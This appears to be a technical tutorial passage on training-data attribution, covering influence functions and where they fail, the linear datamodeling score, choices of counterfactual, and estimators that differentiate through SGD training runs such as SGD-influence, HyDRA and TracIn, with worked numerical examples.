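# Attributing a model's behavior to its training data by following the training run

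## What training-data attribution measures and where the classical formula fails

Training-data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behavior depends on its training examples. Researchers usually want to know what the model would do differently if some of those examples had been absent or had counted for less. They use the answers to explain predictions, find mislabeled or poisoned examples, and choose better training data. Retraining the model without an example measures that example's effect directly, but a training set can hold millions of examples, and each would need its own training run. Many methods therefore estimate the effect from derivatives. The older ones use only the finished model and assume that its parameters minimize the training loss. The methods covered here differentiate through the sequence of updates that produced the model.

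### Training as a function of data weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a little way against the batch's average gradient, with the learning rate setting the length of the move. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some step. The optimizer state is everything the update rule carries from one step to the next. For plain SGD that means only the parameters, while Adam, a common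 optimizer for language models, also keeps running averages of the gradient and its square.

Now attach to each training example $z_i$ a data weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 is normal training and a weight of 0 is removal. With $\theta_k$ for the parameters at step $k$, $\eta_k$ for the learning rate and $\mathcal{B}_k$ for a batch of $B$ examples, the SGD update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_k} w_i \, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_k).$$

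Repeating this $T$ times from the initial parameters gives a training run, the exact sequence of batches, updates and parameter values that ends in the final model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) writes the process as two functions. The first, $\mathcal{A}$, maps the vector of data weights to the final parameters. The second, $\phi$, maps those parameters to a single number, the query value, such as the loss on one test example. Their composition $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$ maps data weights directly to the query value. If the initial parameters and the order of the batches stay fixed, the same weights always produce the same number.

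The influence function is the derivative of $f$ with respect to the data weights, taken where every weight is 1. It gives a straight-line prediction for any other weighting:

$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(w_i - 1).$$

Removing one example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the query is minus that example's derivative. The predicted change for removing a group is the sum of the predictions for its examples. The derivative is hard to compute because $\mathcal{A}$ is an entire training run.

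### The classical formula

Statisticians had a way around the run by the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning. Suppose that training ended at parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over the $N$ training examples. At a minimum the examples' gradients cancel out. Take away example $z_m$ and they no longer do; an imbalance of $1/N$ times its gradient remains, and the minimum shifts until the gradients cancel again. How far it shifts depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes in every direction of parameter space. Where the surface is steep-sided a small shift restores the balance, and where it is nearly flat the minimum can travel a long way. Combining the shift with the gradient of the query gives the classical influence formula:

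$$\text{change in query on removing } z_m \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

In words: query gradient, times inverse Hessian, times example gradient.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, chosen to minimize the average of half the squared distance to 100 data points. The minimum is the mean of the points, and the curvature is 1. For a point 10 above the mean, the formula gives a drop in the mean of 10/100, or 0.1, when the point is removed. The true drop is 10/99, about 0.101.

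The formula also works for practical models if they are simple enough. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on images of handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time. The changes in test loss that the formula predicted closely matched the actual changes.

### Three assumptions and one epoch

The derivation requires that a minimum exists, that it is the only one, and that training ended there. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) states these conditions before applying a modified formula to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all three conditions, but neural networks generally do not.

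The loss may have no minimum. For example, a classifier that already separates its training examples perfectly by label can often keep lowering its loss indefinitely by scaling up its parameters.

The assumption of a unique minimum fails more often. When a network has more parameters than its data can determine, many parameter settings fit equally well, connected by directions along which the loss does not change. The Hessian then has no inverse. The setting a run reaches depends on where it started, so a model retrained from scratch may reach one that could not have been predicted from the curvature around the old solution.

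Large models most clearly violate the third condition, that training reached the minimum. Developers stop early to save computation and avoid overfitting. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) notes that large language models often train for just one epoch because their datasets are so big. Each example then contributes to a single update, and the run stops when the data runs out, whether or not the gradients cancel out. Away from a minimum, the loss surface may curve downward in some directions. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the Hessian is then singular or indefinite and the formula is undefined.

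In practice researchers still get a number out. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small positive constant, the damping term, to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse always exists. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what the resulting number estimates. They split its mismatch with retraining into five parts. Two are ordinary numerical error, from the straight-line approximation and from inverting a huge matrix inexactly, and both were small. The rest dominated:

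- The formula describes a model that restarts from its final parameters, while real retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping keeps the new parameters artificially close to the old ones.
- The final parameters were not at a minimum, so part of what changes on further training has nothing to do with the removed example.

On five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.12. The estimates correlated much better, at 0.52 to 0.99, with the effect of raising the loss on one example while holding the parameters and the model's predictions near where training left them. The individual figures are rough because each network had only 20 removals, but the gap appears in all five. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula accurately estimates something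 other than what people usually want to know. Its estimates may be good enough for finding mislabeled examples, but they don't predict what the training run would have produced without a given example.

A later result shows that the classical formula fails in fewer cases than it first seems. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the individual updates, converges to the classical formula as training goes on, up to a component along the flat directions. The proof allows for several minima, but it requires the learning rate to decay suitably, the parameters to settle at a local minimum quickly enough, and the example's gradient to have no component along the flat directions there. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late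 in training. The classical formula can therefore tolerate several minima if training runs long enough, but the theorem does not justify using it for a model that sees its data only once.

Even where the classical formula returns a sensible number, it ignores when each example appeared in training. It computes everything from the final parameters, so two identical examples get identical scores wherever they appeared, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose we train the one-parameter model by SGD on one point at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, so that each step moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the current point. Skipping a point displaces the estimate, and every later step shrinks the displacement by a tenth. The whole displacement remains if the skipped point came last, but only about half a percent remains if fifty steps followed. The formula also can't account for the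 order of the datasets when a model trains on one and then another.

### Testing scores by retraining

An estimate of a counterfactual needs checking against actual retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the now widely used measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of the examples.
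2. Train a new model on each subset and record the query value. Retraining is itself random, so repeat with several random seeds and take the average.
3. Predict the query value for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it, with each score signed as the effect of including the example.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and by actual value, and compute the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree.

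The average over many queries is the method's LDS. A value of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because only order counts, a method whose predicted changes are all ten times too large can still score 1.

The test takes a lot of compute. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times, for a total of 500 to 10,000 trained models per task. They found that more repeats raised the measured scores. With few repeats, randomness in the retrained models distorts the "actual" ranking, so even a perfect method would score below 1. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise.

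The effect of removing a single example is hard to measure by retraining, because one example among many thousands barely changes the model, while a different random initialization or batch order changes it a good deal more. When Bae and colleagues (2024) shrank the removed group to a single example, the correlation dropped sharply for every method they tested. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe single-example removal as "not broken, just noisy", meaning that the effect exists but takes many retrained models to detect. In *LoRIF* (2026), testing 50 single removals on the small language model GPT2-small, with 50 random seeds, took 2,550 training runs.

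Groups of examples help because their effects add up while the retraining noise stays roughly the same. If the effects of 50,000 training examples simply sum, the total effect varies between random halves of the set by about 110 times the typical spread between single examples' effects. *RL-IF* (2026) uses groups for this reason in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from records of its own attempts. Each of the paper's 100 test subsets holds 4,096 records.

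Attribution scores for individual examples are assumed to be additive. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, states this assumption as the effect of removing a set being roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members. Duplicates can violate it, because deleting either copy may change almost nothing while deleting both removes the information. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) accordingly describes the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as a test of how well additive scores predict. A high LDS is good evidence that the scores work for random subsets, but weaker evidence that they work for a hand-picked group of closely related examples.

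### What following the run costs

Differentiating through the training updates requires none of the three assumptions, because the derivative of the final parameters exists whether or not they are at a minimum. It can also distinguish examples used early in training from those used late. It still relies on a linear approximation of the effect of changing an example's weight from 1 to 0.

Bae and colleagues (2024) explain that the classical formula needs one checkpoint, whereas direct unrolling needs the parameters from all $T$ steps. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, storing them for a run of 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes. To their knowledge in 2024, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300 thousand parameters. The damped classical formula had already been used on a model with 52 billion. Their own method needs only six checkpoints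 because it treats gradients and curvature as constant over stretches of the run.

Ilyas and Engstrom have since computed the exact derivative for much larger models. To test their predictions, they retrained models without random 1% subsets of the training data, keeping the initialization and batch order fixed to remove retraining noise. For an image classifier, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

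## Deciding which counterfactual to estimate

The question "What if this example had been absent?" can mean several things, and an answer that is correct for one meaning may be wrong for another. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initialization and batch order fixed, so they predicted what one particular run would have produced, which is a different task from predicting what a fresh run would produce.

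In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several definitions of influence on a model simple enough to rule out approximation error as the explanation for any disagreement. They trained logistic regression, with a penalty on large parameters, on small images of clothing, and ranked the training images under each definition. Ranking images by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of raising their weight. The ranking by the effect of one further update had almost no correlation with the ranking by the effect of re-optimizing to a new minimum. Changing the query from the loss on a test image to the model's raw score for a class also reordered the images. Two methods can therefore disagree while each correctly estimates its own target, so it is better to choose the target before the method.

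### Remove the example from the whole run or from one step?

A rights holder may want to know how a model would behave if its developer had never used a certain document. That counterfactual removes the document from every training step that used it. An engineer whose training loss jumped at step 40,000 may only want to know what would have happened if one example had been missing from that step's batch.

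Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined removal for a specific training run. Their counterfactual run starts from the same initial parameters and goes through the same batches, but skips the example wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues later formalized single-occurrence removal, which deletes one example from one training step while all else in the run stays fixed. They call its effect trajectory-specific leave-one-out. If the example is $z_m$ and the step is $s$, the altered run is

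$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \frac{\eta_s}{B}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_s,\, i \neq m} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_s),$$

$$\theta'_{k+1} = \theta'_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_k} \nabla L(z_i, \theta'_k) \quad \text{for } k > s,$$

and the effect on the query is $\phi(\theta'_T) - \phi(\theta_T)$. If the query is a test loss, a positive effect means that the example helped. The later batches contain the same examples as before, but their gradients differ because the parameters have shifted.

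The two definitions agree when the model sees each example once, but differ over several epochs. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.1, suppose a point appears fifty steps before the end and again ten steps before the end. If we skip only the earlier appearance, about half a percent of the resulting displacement remains at the end of training. If we skip only the later one, about 35% remains. Removing the point from the whole run combines both effects, and nearly all of the result comes from the later appearance. The effects add to a first approximation, and Hara and colleagues estimate whole-run removal over several epochs by summing the contributions of the individual steps.

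Even in single-epoch training, it can be unclear what counts as one example. A web scrape may contain forty copies of the same article, each with its own index, and the rights holder presumably wants all of them removed.

Both definitions also leave the removed example's place in the batch empty and keep dividing by the original batch size. Deleting the example from the dataset and rerunning training will usually produce a different model from the one these definitions describe, because the data loader may shuffle the shorter list differently and change every later batch. The resulting model then differs from the original because of both the deletion and the new order.

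### Explain this model or the average model?

A company investigating why its deployed chatbot gave a harmful answer cares about that particular chatbot, whereas one deciding whether to license a dataset for next year's models cares about what the training procedure would produce on average.

Ilyas and Engstrom show why the distinction limits what any method can achieve. Let $\hat f(w)$ be a method's prediction of the query value under data weights $w$, and let $f(w)$ be the value after actual retraining, which varies with the initialization and batch order. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

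$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

A better method can shrink the reducible part of the prediction error. The irreducible part is the variance of retraining, which no method that knows only the data can reduce. If training on the same data gives a test loss of 0.9 half the time and 1.1 the other half, the best possible prediction is 1.0, which is off by 0.1 every time. Fixing every source of randomness makes the irreducible part zero, so a method can in principle predict the query value perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution.

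They also argue that predicting the effect on a single model is the harder problem. Anyone with a perfect single-model method can repeat it for many random seeds and average the answers to get a perfect prediction for the average model, but a prediction for the average model doesn't give the effect on any particular one. Suppose that removing an example raises the loss by 0.3 under one seed and lowers it by 0.1 under another. The average effect is a rise of 0.1, and neither model's owner can work out from that what happened in their own run. However, their method takes three to five times as much compute for a single query as training the model, so averaging over ten seeds would take the compute of 30 to 50 training runs. For one planned deletion, training ten models with the data and ten without would take less compute.

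Bae and colleagues chose to estimate the average effect across runs because the effect of removing an example from a single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". They estimate the expected change in the final parameters over the random selection of batches, starting from a fixed initialization. To account for the initialization as well, they average the scores from several trained models. Averaging over batch selection also simplifies record-keeping, because the method doesn't need the exact step at which the model trained on each example.

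Averaging over training runs makes sense when the scores will guide future training. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data that looks unimportant in one run may matter in the next, and calls for scores that account for this. Testing more queries on the same model doesn't solve the problem, because all queries share the noise of the run that produced the model, so their errors are correlated (*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*). However, an average can miss an example's effect, since the example may make outcomes more variable without changing their mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data.

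For a model already in use, the particulars of its training run are part of the explanation for its behavior. If the batch order happened to make one document unusually influential, averaging over other orders would hide the effect the investigator is looking for.

### Does later data depend on the model?

So far we have assumed that later batches don't depend on what the model learned earlier. That holds for a fixed collection of text, but in online reinforcement learning the model gathers its own data, so removing one record changes how the model acts and therefore the records it gathers later.

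Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two counterfactuals for this setting. Replay removes the learning effect of one record and pushes the altered learner through the rest of the recorded data. Recollection keeps history fixed up to and including that record, then lets the altered learner collect new data. If later data doesn't depend on the learner, recollection gives the average of replay over the possible continuations. Otherwise it adds a correction:

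$$\text{recollected effect} = \text{expected replay effect} + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\, F(c).$$

Here $c$ is a possible continuation of the run, $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which its probability changes with the record's weight, and $F(c)$ is the query value that the original learner reaches at the end of $c$. The correction is large when changing the record's weight makes very different continuations more likely.

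Rege proves that the two effects can even have opposite signs. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward or nothing. In a simplified version, both options always give a reward. The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing option A, chooses A, and receives a reward, which raises the probability to 50%. The update rule divides each reward by the probability of the choice, so less likely choices cause larger updates. With a large learning rate in the second round, choosing A again raises the probability of A to 98%, while choosing B lowers it to 2%.

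Now cancel the first update, so that the learner enters the second round still at 25%:

- **Replay.** If the recorded second choice was A, it is now a less likely choice and causes a larger update, taking the learner to 99.9% instead of 98.2%. If it was B, the learner ends at 2.3% instead of 1.8%. Either way, cancelling the first update slightly raises the final probability of A.
- **Recollection.** The altered learner chooses A in the second round only a quarter of the time, instead of half. Its final probability of choosing A averages 27%, down from 50%.

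Replay makes the first update seem to hurt option A slightly, though the update actually nearly doubled option A's average final probability. More replays can't fix this because, as Rege shows, two environments can match in the probability of every continuation and in every possible replay, yet respond differently to a changed learner.

The recollected effect is still recoverable from logs if the learner influences later data only through its choice of actions. One can then reweight each recorded continuation by how likely the altered learner would have been to take the same actions, relative to the original learner:

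$$\Lambda = \prod_{k>s} \frac{\pi_{\theta'_k}(a_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_k \mid x_k)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a learner with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The original learner must have had some chance of producing every continuation that the altered one could produce. A language model that answers prompts from a fixed list and gets its rewards from a fixed grader would satisfy the condition on influence. It would fail if an unknown rule picked the next prompts according to the model's current ability.

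Replay can still be a reasonable approximation. Rege proves that, in the bandit, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. *RL-IF* offers some experimental support. Its full estimator includes the effect of a removed record on later data collection, and a reduced version, which needs less compute, leaves that effect out. On two simulated walking robots, with new data collected during retraining, the reduced version reached linear datamodeling scores of 0.191 and 0.218, against 0.192 and 0.218 for the full one. The experiment covered only two rounds of data collection, which gave the altered learner little opportunity to change its later data. Both versions also scored low, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. *RL-IF* cautions that the effect on data collection may matter more elsewhere.

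### What to log

These choices determine what a developer has to record, some of which they can't reconstruct later. To retrace a run, Hara and colleagues store the indices of the examples in each batch, the learning rate and the parameters at every step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the calculation must match the optimizer that trained the model. For Adam and its variants, that means including the full optimizer state. They found only a small remaining error from rounding and from graphics processors that don't repeat calculations exactly.

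Developers have little reason not to log the batch indices, which record the order of the training data. For 100,000 steps of 1,000 examples each, at eight bytes per index, the indices take up 0.8 gigabytes, whereas storing a billion parameters at every step would take 400 terabytes. With the indices, the initial optimizer state, the learning rates and the random seeds, a developer can recompute the parameters when needed.

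An outside auditor may have the training data and the final model but no record of the run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the auditor then has to measure how sensitive the model is to an example now, rather than how much the example contributed to training. Their reference procedure continues training from the final parameters twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and compares the results. This removes the effect of changes that further training would have caused anyway, and repeating the comparison with different random data orders reduces the noise. Simple products of gradients predicted the results well at first but got worse as the further training grew longer. Influence-function methods were steadier but never did as well as the simpler methods at their best. Sensitivity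 is weaker evidence for an audit, because a document may have shaped the model early in training and still make little difference to further training.

| Practical question | What to estimate | What to log during training |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a deployed model, with the developer's records | Effect of removal from the whole run, for this model, with initialization and batch order fixed | Initial parameters and optimizer state, example indices for every batch, learning rates, optimizer settings, random seeds |
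| Auditing a deployed model, with only the final model and the training data | Sensitivity to leaving the example out of further training | Nothing |
| Valuing a dataset for future models | Average effect, over many runs, of removing the dataset from the whole run | A few checkpoints from each of several runs, learning rates, number of steps, and which dataset each training stage used |
| Debugging one batch | Single-occurrence removal in this run | Example indices, learning rates, parameters and optimizer state from that step to the end, or enough to recompute them |
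| Judging one record that the learner collected itself | Effect of removing the record's update, with later data collected anew | Everything needed to debug a batch, plus each situation, action and reward, and the probability of each action |

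## Differentiating through the steps of stochastic gradient descent

A developer who has logged a training run can estimate the effect of removing an example from one step without rerunning the later steps. The removal shifts the parameters slightly, and each later update shrinks, stretches or rotates that shift, depending on the curvature of the loss. Unrolled differentiation estimates the resulting shift in the final parameters. Hara and colleagues introduced this calculation to data attribution in 2019 and called the difference between the altered and original parameters SGD-influence.

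### Deriving the estimator

Suppose that example $z_m$ is in the batch at step $s$. Multiply its loss by a weight $w$ at that step only, so that $w=1$ gives the original run and $w=0$ gives single-occurrence removal. The parameters up to $\theta_s$ don't depend on $w$. In the update at step $s$, $w$ multiplies the example's gradient, so

$$\frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{dw} = -\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta_s).$$

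At a later step $k$ the update no longer contains $w$, but it starts from shifted parameters. The shift carries over to the new parameters, and it also changes the batch gradient that the update subtracts. For a small shift, the change in the gradient is the Hessian times the shift. With $H_k$ for the Hessian of the batch's average loss at $\theta_k$, and $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, the chain rule gives

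$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{dw} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{dw}.$$

Apply this rule at every step from $s+1$ to the end, then multiply by the gradient of the query. Removal lowers $w$ by 1, which reverses the sign:

$$\text{change in query} \approx \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s).$$

The gradient on the right is taken at the parameters the model had when it trained on the example, whereas the classical formula uses the final parameters. If the model had already learned what the example teaches, this gradient is small and so is the effect. Multiplying the gradient by $\eta_s/B$ gives how far the example moved the parameters. The query gradient on the left converts what remains of that shift at the end of training into a change in the query.

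The product in the middle describes how later training changes the displacement. Along a direction with curvature $h$, one step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the displacement at each step, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten steps. A curvature of 0.01 leaves more than a third after 1,000 steps. Where the loss curves downward, the displacement grows, and a curvature of −0.01 nearly triples it over 1,000 steps. The formula contains no inverse, so it still works in the flat and downward-curving directions where the classical formula fails.

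These factors apply only to plain SGD. Deng and colleagues derived a separate version for AdamW, the variant of Adam used to train most current models.

### Three points in three orders

We can check the formula by hand on a model with one parameter, $\theta$. It starts at 0, the loss is half the squared distance from $\theta$ to the current point $x$, and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient is $\theta - x$ and the curvature is 1, so each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current point and halves any earlier change to $\theta$. The model trains once on each of the points 4, 2 and 6. The query is the final value of $\theta$, and we want to know how it would change if we skipped the 4.

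| Order | Parameter before the 4 | Gradient of the 4 | Change from the formula | Final value | Final value without the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 6 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 × (−4) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 × (−3) × 0.5 = −0.75 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

The formula gives the true change in every case here because the gradient is a linear function of the parameter, which makes a linear approximation exact when we remove a single step. The 4 matters most in the middle position. When it comes first, two later steps shrink its effect, and when it comes last, the parameter is already close to 4 and barely moves.

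The classical formula gives the 4 zero influence in every order, because the optimum is the mean of the three points, which is also 4, and the gradient of the 4 is zero there. This is correct for a model trained to its optimum, since the mean of 2 and 6 is also 4. If we use the final parameters in place of the optimum, as people do with neural networks, the formula is still wrong in the order 2, 4, 6. It predicts that removing the 4 raises the parameter by about 0.08, but the parameter actually falls by 0.75.

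### Working backward from the query

Following displacements forward takes one vector the size of the model for every training example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by starting from the query and moving backward through the stored run:

1. Set a vector $u$ to the query gradient at the final parameters, and set every example's score to zero.
2. Load the last step's batch, learning rate and starting parameters.
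3. For each example in the batch, compute its gradient at those parameters, take the dot product with $u$, multiply by $\eta/B$, and add the result to the example's score.
4. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta H u$, where $H$ is the Hessian for that batch.
5. Load the previous step and repeat from 3 until the start of training.

Step 4 needs only the product $Hu$, not the matrix $H$ itself, which would have 90 billion entries for a network of 300,000 parameters. Differentiating the dot product of $u$ and the batch gradient with respect to the parameters, with $u$ held fixed, gives $Hu$. This calculation, called a Hessian-vector product, takes a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient, so the running time of the whole backward pass grows in proportion to the length of training. Each query needs its own backward pass, which scores every training example for that query.

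For the order 2, 4, 6, $u$ starts at 1 because the query is the parameter itself. The 6 gets a score of −1.75 and $u$ drops to 0.5. The 4 then gets −0.75, $u$ drops to 0.25, and the 2 gets −0.25. Each score equals the true effect of skipping that point alone. The scores add up to −2.75, but skipping all three points leaves the parameter at 0, a fall of 4.25. The totals differ because each score is calculated with the other two steps still in place, and those steps shrink earlier displacements. The same discrepancy arises when the algorithm estimates the effect of removing an example from a run of several epochs by adding up the scores for each of its appearances.

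### Tests on small networks

Hara and colleagues first tested the estimates on problems small enough that they could retrain the model with each example left out in turn. They used 200 training examples from each of three datasets: census records, newsgroup posts about PC or Mac hardware, and handwritten ones and sevens. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of eight units on each dataset. The query was the average loss on 200 held-out examples, and they compared their estimates with those from the classical formula.

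They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For logistic regression, the unrolled estimates scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the classical formula 0.70 to 0.85. For the neural networks, the unrolled estimates scored 0.45 to 0.75 and the classical formula 0.27 to 0.54. Unrolling was more accurate on all six tasks, but a tau of 0.45 means that the estimated and true rankings order only about 72% of pairs the same way. The test was also slightly lenient because it compared the estimates with the true parameter shift multiplied by the query gradient, which leaves out any error from treating the loss itself as linear.

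The theory gives little reassurance about longer runs. For losses that curve upward in every direction, with curvature between $\lambda$ and $\Lambda$, Hara and colleagues bound the error in the estimated parameter shift by

$$\sqrt{2\,\big(h(\lambda)^2 + h(\Lambda)^2\big)}, \qquad h(a) = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\|\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s)\|\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_k a).$$

Here $h(a)$ is how large the shift would be at the end of training if the curvature were $a$ everywhere. The bound shrinks as later steps accumulate, but the true shift is never larger than $h(\lambda)$, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound too. For neural networks, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run, provided the learning rate decays during training and peaks lower in longer runs. Their proof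 also relies on assumptions that simplify real training.

The practical aim was data cleansing, or finding training examples whose removal makes the model more accurate. Hara and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They scored every training image by its effect on the loss on 10,000 held-out images, removed the most harmful ones and retrained. Over 30 random splits of the data, removing 10 to 1,000 images from MNIST, or 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10, lowered the test error by a statistically significant amount. With 100 images removed, the error fell in 25 of 30 trials on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10.

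Random removal and two outlier detectors produced no significant improvement, and the classical formula helped less than unrolling. One of the detectors mostly selected images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which did not harm the model. The unrolled scores selected images with confusing shapes, such as badly written digits.

Storing the parameters from every step was manageable at this scale. The largest network that Hara and colleagues used had about 300,000 parameters, which take up about 1.2 megabytes per step. The CIFAR-10 setup used 40,000 images in batches of 64, so 20 epochs took 12,500 steps and would require about 15 gigabytes of storage.

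Hara and colleagues also tried a shortcut that retraces only the last epoch, which cuts the storage by a factor of 20. It cleansed the data about as well as the full method. However, their main test favored the shortcut, because it removed the images from only the last of the 20 epochs. In their appendix, they also test removal from all 20 epochs and again describe the two versions as comparable. The shortcut makes sense when every example returns each epoch and later training erases most of its earlier effects. As Bae and colleagues point out, it can't measure the effect of data that the model saw only early on, such as data from an earlier training stage. It also saves nothing for a language model that trains for a single epoch, since the last epoch is the whole run.

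### Leaving out the curvature

Hessian-vector products take up much of the computing time, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, proposed doing without them. Their method, HyDRA, runs forward through training and keeps a vector $v_i$ for each example it tracks, holding the derivative of the current parameters with respect to that example's weight. Their training also uses weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, at a rate set by a constant $\lambda$. For plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the exact rule is

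$$v_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,v_i - \eta H v_i - \eta\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta).$$

The fast version of HyDRA sets $H$ to zero, so a displacement fades only through weight decay, at the same rate in every direction. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST runs, weight decay removes at most about 3% of a displacement over 20 epochs, so the approximation treats displacements as nearly permanent.

Without the curvature term, tracking 20,000 examples for one epoch on a network of 176,122 parameters took about 3 minutes instead of 49 hours. HyDRA can also reuse its vectors for any number of queries, whereas the backward method needs a new pass for each. But the vectors alone take about 12 gigabytes of memory for 50,000 images and the smaller of the paper's two networks, which has 61,706 parameters.

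In the three-point example, which has no weight decay, dropping the curvature removes the halving at each later step. HyDRA's predicted change from skipping the 4 is then −2 when the 4 comes first, −1.5 when it comes second and −0.25 when it comes last. The true changes are −0.5, −0.75 and −0.25, so only the last prediction is right, and HyDRA wrongly ranks the first position as the most influential instead of the second.

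Chen and colleagues prove that the error is bounded. If training converges, the learning rate never rises, and a few milder conditions hold, the error in $v_i$ at step $t$ is less than

$$L_{\max}\,M\,\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_t\,\lambda},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction and $M$ is an upper limit on the size of the true $v_i$. But $\lambda$ is usually tiny. At their MNIST setting of 0.00002, even a constant learning rate and a largest curvature of 1 allow an error 50,000 times $M$. They also state that the error vanishes in the long run if the learning rate decays exponentially, which can't be true in general. Exponentially decaying learning rates add up to a finite total, so weight decay never finishes removing the errors made early in training.

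In experiments, leaving out the Hessian seemed to matter less than the bound suggested. For 500 clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, the versions with and without the Hessian gave almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.986, and disagreed on whether an image helped or hurt in only 1.4% of cases. The classical formula's rank correlation with the Hessian version was 0.820. HyDRA also helped remove wrong labels from CIFAR-10. When 80% of the labels were wrong, discarding the 80% of images with the lowest scores and retraining raised accuracy from 31% to 72%, compared with 42% for the classical formula. But when half the labels in Fashion-MNIST were wrong, filtering by HyDRA did no better than training on all the data. None of these experiments compared the scores with the results of retraining on different subsets of the data.

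TracIn drops all carrying-forward. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define an example's score as

$$\sum_{k:\, z_m\in\mathcal{B}_k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_k)^\top\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k).$$

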